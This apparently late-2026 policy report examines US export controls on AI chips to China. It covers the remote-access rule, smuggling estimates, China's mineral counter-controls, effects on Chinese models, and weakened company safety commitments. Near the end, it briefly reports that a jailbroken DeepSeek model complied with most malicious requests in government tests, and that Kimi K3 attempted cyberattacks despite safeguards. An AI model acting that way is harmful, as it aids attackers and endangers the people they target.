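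The testing requirement also helps the government collect its payment. Pillsbury points out that the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made elsewhere have to enter the country first. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, exempting those that stay to serve American data centres. The government can therefore collect its share as an import duty instead of imposing an export tax.

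Oddly, under the policy a Chinese company has some hope of approval if it applies to have H200s delivered to Beijing, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for its data centre in Malaysia.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access, released on 16 November 2026, took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen summit. It responds to Chinese companies renting foreign chips that they can't buy. Its stated aim is to undermine such companies' ability "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's word for AI. The official target had therefore moved from weapons to the training of AI models in general.

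**The threshold.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The companies in question are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

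so 758 of them exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would too, or five of the racks in which Nvidia sells them.

The threshold is small for a frontier developer, but not trivial. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could do the same amount of computing in about five months. Training a current frontier model would take far more.

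The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that operate as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips between connected buildings. Renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators still seems to be legal. Chips scattered this way would be more useful for serving customers, which can happen in many places at once, than for training one large model. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips there haven't been exported, so on paper a Chinese company could rent American chips more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia.

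**Customer checks.** A company selling chips to a data centre must now obtain the data centre's screening records, which must cover who owns or controls the companies renting the chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. If the data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after the sale, it needs a licence for the chips it already has, according to the National Law Review (2026).

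Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) finds no explanation of how BIS will judge these applications, or of what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no answer by the deadline.

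**Recommender systems.** Exporters don't need a licence for computing used only to rank, filter or suggest existing products or content, as long as they report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video app could use rented chips to choose its users' next clips, but not to train a model that makes new clips. The same chips can do both, so the exemption depends heavily on honest reporting.

Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from there. This brings the number of countries with such a requirement to about 45. In these five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. This exemption should help Amazon, Microsoft and Google take business from local data-centre operators.

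**Chip designers.** Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The rule makes this harder by requiring factories to get a licence for certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the requirement will immediately disrupt some designers in Israel, even though the rule is meant for China.

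**The end of the Diffusion Rule.** The same document formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model parameters. The old rule let a customer import chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half that, but it counts computing provided to restricted companies rather than chips delivered, so the two aren't directly comparable.

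BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It previously advised that its regulations didn't cover computing provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed, as WilmerHale notes. BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, because chips exported "for" a Chinese company always included chips in a data centre where that company used more than half the computing. But in the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public what further regulation might be necessary for customers who train large models in the cloud, which suggests it didn't consider the matter settled.

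The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Bessent had complained that Commerce blocked action for months.

### China's counter-controls

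China has few advanced chips to withhold, but it refines about 91 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 94 percent of rare-earth magnets, according to figures repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three have military uses, and gallium and germanium are also used in semiconductors.

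In April 2025, shortly after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require licences for several rare earths. In October it greatly expanded the controls and in effect copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad, covering some foreign products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. It promised case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips and military AI.

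The October expansion came less than two weeks after BIS adopted its Affiliates Rule. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, and the rule extended the licence requirement to any foreign company at least half owned by organisations on the list. At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea to suspend both measures for a year. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) report.

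Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. Lutnick may have contributed by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, a remark that the *Financial Times* reported had offended Chinese leaders. In September the regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep out the H200, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch.

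Beijing seems to have cared more about creating customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, and avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off, than about reaching superintelligence first. A government determined to get there first would probably have taken every H20 and H200 it could get. Discouraging purchases may also have been a bargaining tactic, and approving some H200s suggests that Beijing did not want to give up American chips altogether.

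### Military use, lead and bargaining

US officials have used chip controls to weaken China's military, to keep an American lead in AI and to win concessions in trade talks. If the concern is nuclear weapons design, a chip doesn't become safer to sell when China resumes shipping magnets. The H20 may not have been very dangerous. If so, selling it did little harm, and the official reason for the April ban was weak.

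The aim of keeping a lead in AI can justify opposite policies. In 2022, BIS restricted the H100 to limit what China could do with AI. In 2026, it justified possible sales of the H200, which has the same TPP and faster memory, by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI. The 50 percent cap is a compromise between withholding chips, as Biden's team preferred, and spreading American technology, as David Sacks wanted, but it could still permit large exports. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, it could seek licences to send 500,000 to China. Together, those chips would have about 660 times the computing power at which the November rule starts to restrict a foreign data centre.

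Bargaining creates a different conflict, because a control is only useful in a negotiation if the government is prepared to give it up. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, and those companies can presumably still do so while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found no substantive public reason from BIS for the latest extension, which matched the trade truce. Suspending the rule also showed Beijing that China's mineral controls work, which gives Beijing a reason to keep them ready.

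Washington has not traded away every control. Bessent, who announced the truce extension in September 2026, also pushed for the November rule on remote access, which Washington put into effect during the negotiations. Beijing threatened countermeasures but a few days later extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban until January. Both governments apparently wanted to keep the truce while still competing over chips. When Washington did relax controls, it did so in exchange for minerals or money, not for any limit on how China develops AI.

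## What the chip controls have changed

The export controls are an imperfect natural experiment. The United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips while most other countries kept theirs, but none of those countries is similar enough to China to show what would have happened if it had kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022. The restrictions also kept changing. Nvidia could sell China the H800 until October 2023 and then the H20, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad the whole time.

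Enforcement was uneven too. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the department had stalled the listing for months. Chinese models from 2024 and 2026 therefore show the effects of different controls.

### China's supply of compute

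Chinese developers get compute from legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and data centres abroad. Analysts add these up in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of operations per second. Legal imports are the easiest to count. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, equal to about 220,000 H100s.

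Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe were smuggled, discounts allegations that may be false, and scales up the total for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), and its median is 700,000.

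Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the share is 10 percent as they do if it is 80 percent.

Almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions come from two cases that no court has decided. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but nobody has established where the other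 50,000 chips went.

In the best-established case, which is much smaller, the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

Trade records provide some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Traders could create such a gap by hiding the destination from Malaysian officials but declaring the goods in China, although trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

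*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. C4ADS could document only about $20 million in university purchases and Asian shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This could mean that most smuggling leaves no clear record, or that there is less of it than Epoch AI thinks.

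Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that remote access to chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026, or a third of the compute that China can use to train frontier models. ChinaTalk's April estimate, which used an earlier version of its model, was more than a third of all Chinese compute. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by over 60 percent.

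| What is counted | Estimator | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 140,000 chips, not converted | 20,000–800,000 |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Rented in 2026 | IFP | 1 million | – |
| Rented in November 2026 | ChinaTalk | 1.2 million | "Illustrative" |

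The three smuggling estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method.

IFP estimates China's total compute in 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, while ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 6 million. ChinaTalk's earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million by counting chips and 2.8 million by working out how much computing China's AI services need. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate was made by someone who already knew the first. ChinaTalk was confident of the result only to within a factor of ten.

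Many of the people who supply these numbers have a stake in the policy. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends extending the American lead. C4ADS gets most of its money from the US government, and ChinaTalk wants the government to enforce the November rule strictly. High estimates of smuggling and renting support these positions. Nvidia benefits from the opposite view, that the controls don't hold China back. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", a claim disputed in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

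The controls almost certainly left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would pay that if they could order from Nvidia. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure in November 2026, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. According to ChinaTalk, the chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies now rent in total.

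A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the loss. In November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China and other restricted destinations had consistently brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that about 2 million of them, or 9 percent, were in China. With a fifth of the world's supply, China would have had 4.4 million. (This is crude. Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023, not all AI chips come from Nvidia, and the figures leave out renting.)

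CNAS (2026) reports that TSMC's manufacturing capacity limits how many AI chips companies can get, so other customers, many of them American, probably bought most of the chips that the controls kept from China. If so, the controls were meant to slow China but also helped American companies develop AI faster.

### What happened to the models

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese company making up for weaker chips with better engineering. According to its technical report on V3, DeepSeek's engineers coped with the H800's slow links by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and sending each piece of text to at most four servers. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The widely quoted training cost of under $6 million covered only the final run, not earlier experiments.

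V3 shows that the 2022 rule didn't prevent near-frontier training. It is weak evidence about the later rules, which banned the H800.

DeepSeek has described limited compute as a constraint, even with its efficiency gains. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company said the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

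The chip shortage seems to have affected running models before it clearly affected training them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot apologised in July 2025 for the slowness of its new model, Kimi K2. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. A company that can train a good model but can't serve many customers earns less money to fund the next one.

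By late 2026 executives were also talking about training. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected slower training and later updates for its Hunyuan models. Alibaba's Eddie Wu warned that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Both men had some reason not to exaggerate the problem, because it could worry their investors, although a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a late model.

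Startups may suffer more. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Lin also cites a Reuters report of 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule and that the new American rule could push it into 2027. But the rule was only a week old, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. It can hardly have caused most of a delay that already existed, unless landlords had started cutting off customers early. (Oracle had cancelled a large lease to Tencent at the start of the month.)

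**Why the gap is not wider.** 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that worries about AI risk, gives one explanation in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, Chinese developers should be about 13 months behind, but they are only six and a half. IFP attributes roughly half of the expected gap to distillation, and considers it worth as much as having four times as many chips. These figures fit a simple rule, in which *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese compute:

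lag in months = 13 × log(*R*)/log(16).

Under this rule, a US-to-China compute ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months, and a ratio of 4 gives 6.5 months. Each doubling of China's compute would therefore shorten the lag by a little over three months. If the controls have roughly halved China's compute, they have added about three months to the lag. The rule depends on the accuracy of IFP's estimates. Chinese laboratories can also catch up in ways other than distillation. Epoch AI points out that researchers gossip, change jobs and work out from public information how a leading laboratory did something. Such copying weakens the link between a country's chips and the quality of its models.

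ChinaTalk's model of the November rule has a similar limitation, because it measures compute rather than capability. In the model, stopping another 10 percent of China's rented compute would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The article's title refers to six months of "AI lead", but ChinaTalk expects the effect on capability to be smaller than the effect on compute. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, put the possible gap between the countries' models at nine months. That figure includes the effect of American companies' measures against distillation, so the controls would account for only part of the gap.

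Leaks also make it hard to judge what Chinese developers could do under controls that worked. Only two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. No authority has confirmed this. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad, which was generally legal at the time.

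### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. The state's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 (47 percent more) and 344 billion in 2024 (69 percent more). The larger increase after 2022 is consistent with the controls having increased Beijing's effort, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. The 2019 round also came a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so it was not free of American influence either.

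The controls both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make for them.

The controls have shifted Chinese demand towards domestic chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of the market in 2028. Beijing's own policies account for part of this shift. It has blocked most H200 imports, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing has told chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes a drive to localise nearly the whole chip supply chain.

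Huawei can hold a large share of China's restricted market and still produce little computing power compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. It projected that Huawei's computing output would still fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's over that period, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who also supports controls, cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that Huawei's output will be 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026.

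SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. But the share of Huawei's AI chips that work rose in a year from about 20 percent to nearly 40, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025. Memory is now a tighter limit on production. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 16 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips have Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, or on slower substitutes.

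Chinese AI companies also give up some progress on their models to become self-sufficient. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a choice between improving models now and preparing for tighter sanctions later. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, and moving away from Nvidia's software takes time its engineers could have spent on the model.

The controls have therefore probably increased China's determination to make chips while reducing the number it can make. It is unclear which effect will be larger by 2030. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict enforcement, the United States could have 5 to 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms by then, depending almost entirely on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. If Trump instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the estimate falls to 3 to 5 times.

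Ending the controls now would probably not end China's drive for self-sufficiency, since by 2026 Beijing was turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell. Huang argues that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology and remove the incentive to replace that technology, and this may have been true in 2022.

### Did the controls make anyone safer?

The main safety argument for the controls is that a longer lead would let American developers slow down without losing to China. Amodei relies on this argument in his September essay. His company, Anthropic, competes with the companies that the controls would hold back. It has written that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

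If the argument is right, American companies or their government should take more precautions when the lead is long than when it is short. Critics of the controls instead expect restrictions to convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, which should lead China to put more effort into frontier AI and be less willing to cooperate.

In October 2023, when the US lead over China was long, Biden required AI companies to report safety tests. Trump cancelled the requirement when China was much closer. The change of president explains this reversal better than the change in the lead does, because Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, though the timing also fits the prediction that a longer lead leaves more room for safety measures. Since then, the United States has remained several months ahead without requiring any company to use that time for testing.

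If US companies have used their lead over China to slow down, the clearest examples are the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Both companies paused because of safety concerns about their own systems, in the same year that the Chinese model Kimi K3 briefly ranked third in the world. A comfortable lead may have made the decision easier, but it doesn't seem to have been the reason for it.

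A single American company can't really use the national lead over China to slow down, because its American competitors would overtake it while China was still behind. The leading American companies would have to slow down together, through a pact or a law. Export controls can lengthen the time available for this, but they don't give any company a reason to slow down first.

Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington said they would feel more comfortable about pacing if the United States were further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when asked how far would be enough. Qian thinks the reason is partly psychological. Americans who see a lead in the benchmarks worry about China's electricity, data or engineers instead. Yet electricity can't replace missing chips, and 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019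 were still at one in 2025. If each advantage that China loses only draws attention to another, the wish to get ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

This is a strong reply to the argument as politicians use it, though it doesn't show that a lead is useless. Unless a government commits to a figure in advance, anyone can say that the lead is still too short. It could promise, for example, that a lead of more than nine months would trigger longer testing for every American developer.

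The evidence that the controls provoked a race is mixed. Beijing retaliated with restrictions on minerals and put more money into chips, as critics of the controls would expect. But its AI plans and its reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 don't suggest a rush towards superintelligence. The controls may even have made a race less attractive to Beijing by making it harder to win.

The controls did not stop the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi agreed on a safety channel in September 2026, four years after the first major controls, and met again on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Still, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expected the new restrictions to test the détente. The damage to trust is the hardest effect to assess, because nobody knows what Beijing would have agreed to if Washington had kept selling it chips. Chinese officials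 who suspect that talk of restraint is a trap can point to the controls as evidence.

**Side effects.** Some of the ways Chinese companies cope with the chip shortage create new risks. Mint suggests that the shortage helps explain why they publish their models' weights, since companies abroad with plenty of chips can then run the models for customers. Chinese companies also have commercial and political reasons to publish weights, but if Mint is right, the controls have encouraged releases that nobody can take back. ChinaTalk also raises the possibility that the November rule will lead to more attempts to steal weights from American laboratories.

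Smuggling could make a future agreement harder to verify. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments can restrain AI only if they know where most of the chips are, and smuggled chips often leave no formal record. Even one percent of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate could repeat V3's final training run in about 18 days if gathered in one place. A large Chinese chip industry would also make verification harder, because inspectors would have more factories to watch.

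Better enforcement of the chip controls could help to verify an agreement on AI. The customer checks in the November rule require data centres to record who uses their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Inspectors could use the same technology to monitor compliance, if the Chinese government trusted location data from an American company.

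## Company safety commitments under competition

AI companies wrote most of the safety rules they follow, so they can change them. When a company loosens a rule, it usually publishes the new text and a reason. These documents are some of the most direct evidence on whether rivalry with China weakens safety commitments, though a company may leave out embarrassing reasons.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai, which was then called Zhipu. Each company promised to decide which risks it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If it could not keep a model's risks below its own thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

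The Seoul text does not mention China or any other competitor, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. For the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described how it was carrying out its voluntary commitments, including through an internal Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and a board committee that oversees major releases. Ten weeks later, OpenAI published a framework that allows it an exception if its rivals are less careful.

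### Exceptions for careless rivals

Google DeepMind had already made some of its safeguards conditional. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended certain measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. It reasoned that some precautions do little for society if only one company takes them. Strong protection against theft, for example, is less useful if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from someone else. The framework names no company or country.

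On the same day, Google dropped a separate pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They didn't name China, but they almost certainly meant it. This is the clearest case of a large AI company giving international rivalry as a reason to drop a limit. Google also had a commercial reason, since some of its American competitors were already seeking military work.

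Meta's framework of the same month also depends on rivals, though less obviously. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk. That promise doesn't apply if another company has already released a model that gives the same help, so Meta's standard can loosen as competitors release stronger models, even if the text stays the same. Meta doesn't name any rival in its rules, but it presented open releases as essential to American leadership when it announced the framework.

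In its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, it revised the framework to allow the release of more dangerous models if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

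OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions only under strict conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. However, the Safety Advisory Group may consider the danger from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. None of these conditions applies to that judgement, so a careless rival could affect a release without OpenAI announcing anything.

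OpenAI's April framework came out less than three months after DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone could remove. R1 may have prompted the exception, but Meta also released open-weight models, and OpenAI didn't name any developer. Competition doesn't explain every change in the framework. OpenAI wrote that it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because the problem needed solutions across society and didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

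### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise had been unusually clear. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turned this into a detailed rule. If a model needed better protection against theft than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause training on any equally capable new model until it could provide that protection.

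Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which widened over time. The first version, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. By May 2025, a footnote extended the exception to cases where any frontier developer, including an American company, had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

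Anthropic replaced the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which a developer that paused while others continued without strong safeguards would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed course because of what it expected others to do, like the government in a stag hunt.

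Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

- It is ahead, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safety measures. It must then delay until its own are at least as good.

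Neither situation applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. The first will also be rare if the lead keeps changing hands about every seven weeks. The second depends on the least careful competitor, which could be Chinese, but a developer several months behind might not count. Anthropic mostly reserves "highly capable" for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

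Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new approach. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

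Only the political climate is linked to China, and only indirectly. Anthropic observed that policy had shifted towards AI competitiveness and economic growth, while safety had gained little traction at the federal level. If fear of China caused that shift, it also made a rule for all American developers less likely, and the lack of such a rule helped to weaken Anthropic's promise. Foreign rivalry could plausibly affect a company in this way even when the company is thinking mostly about domestic competitors. But it is uncertain whether fear of China caused the shift, because Trump dislikes regulation more generally.

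Anthropic did not mention China when it explained why it dropped the pledge. Other competitors probably mattered more, since the company discusses China openly elsewhere. In its May 2026 essay on the prospects of the US and China, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on the company's behalf, said that it refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese organisations, wherever they are based.

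In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for GovAI, Williams and Freund call the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy yet. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. He finds the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation, competitive pressure, too simple but not wrong. The revision also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it.

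Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards its old position. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments don't cover. This is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

| Developer | When rivals are less careful | Domestic rival named? | China named? |
|---|---|---|---|
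| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt some safeguards | No | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | A danger that others already create may no longer count | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards, under conditions | No | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no firm duty to delay | No | No |

The Californian law that Newsom signed requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to justify any material change. A company can still weaken its policy, but it must do so publicly. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic has one too.

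### What Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised, but the commitments omit the central promise from Seoul, to stop if the risk is too high. They don't mention the United States or make an exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

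Companies have carried out some of their safety commitments, with mixed results. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. The same month, CAISI tested a newer version of R1 with a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted cyberattacks in government tests in 2026 despite its safeguards.

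Z.ai had made the stronger promise in Seoul, and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. None of the three published a safety framework by the Paris deadline, which some Western signatories also missed.

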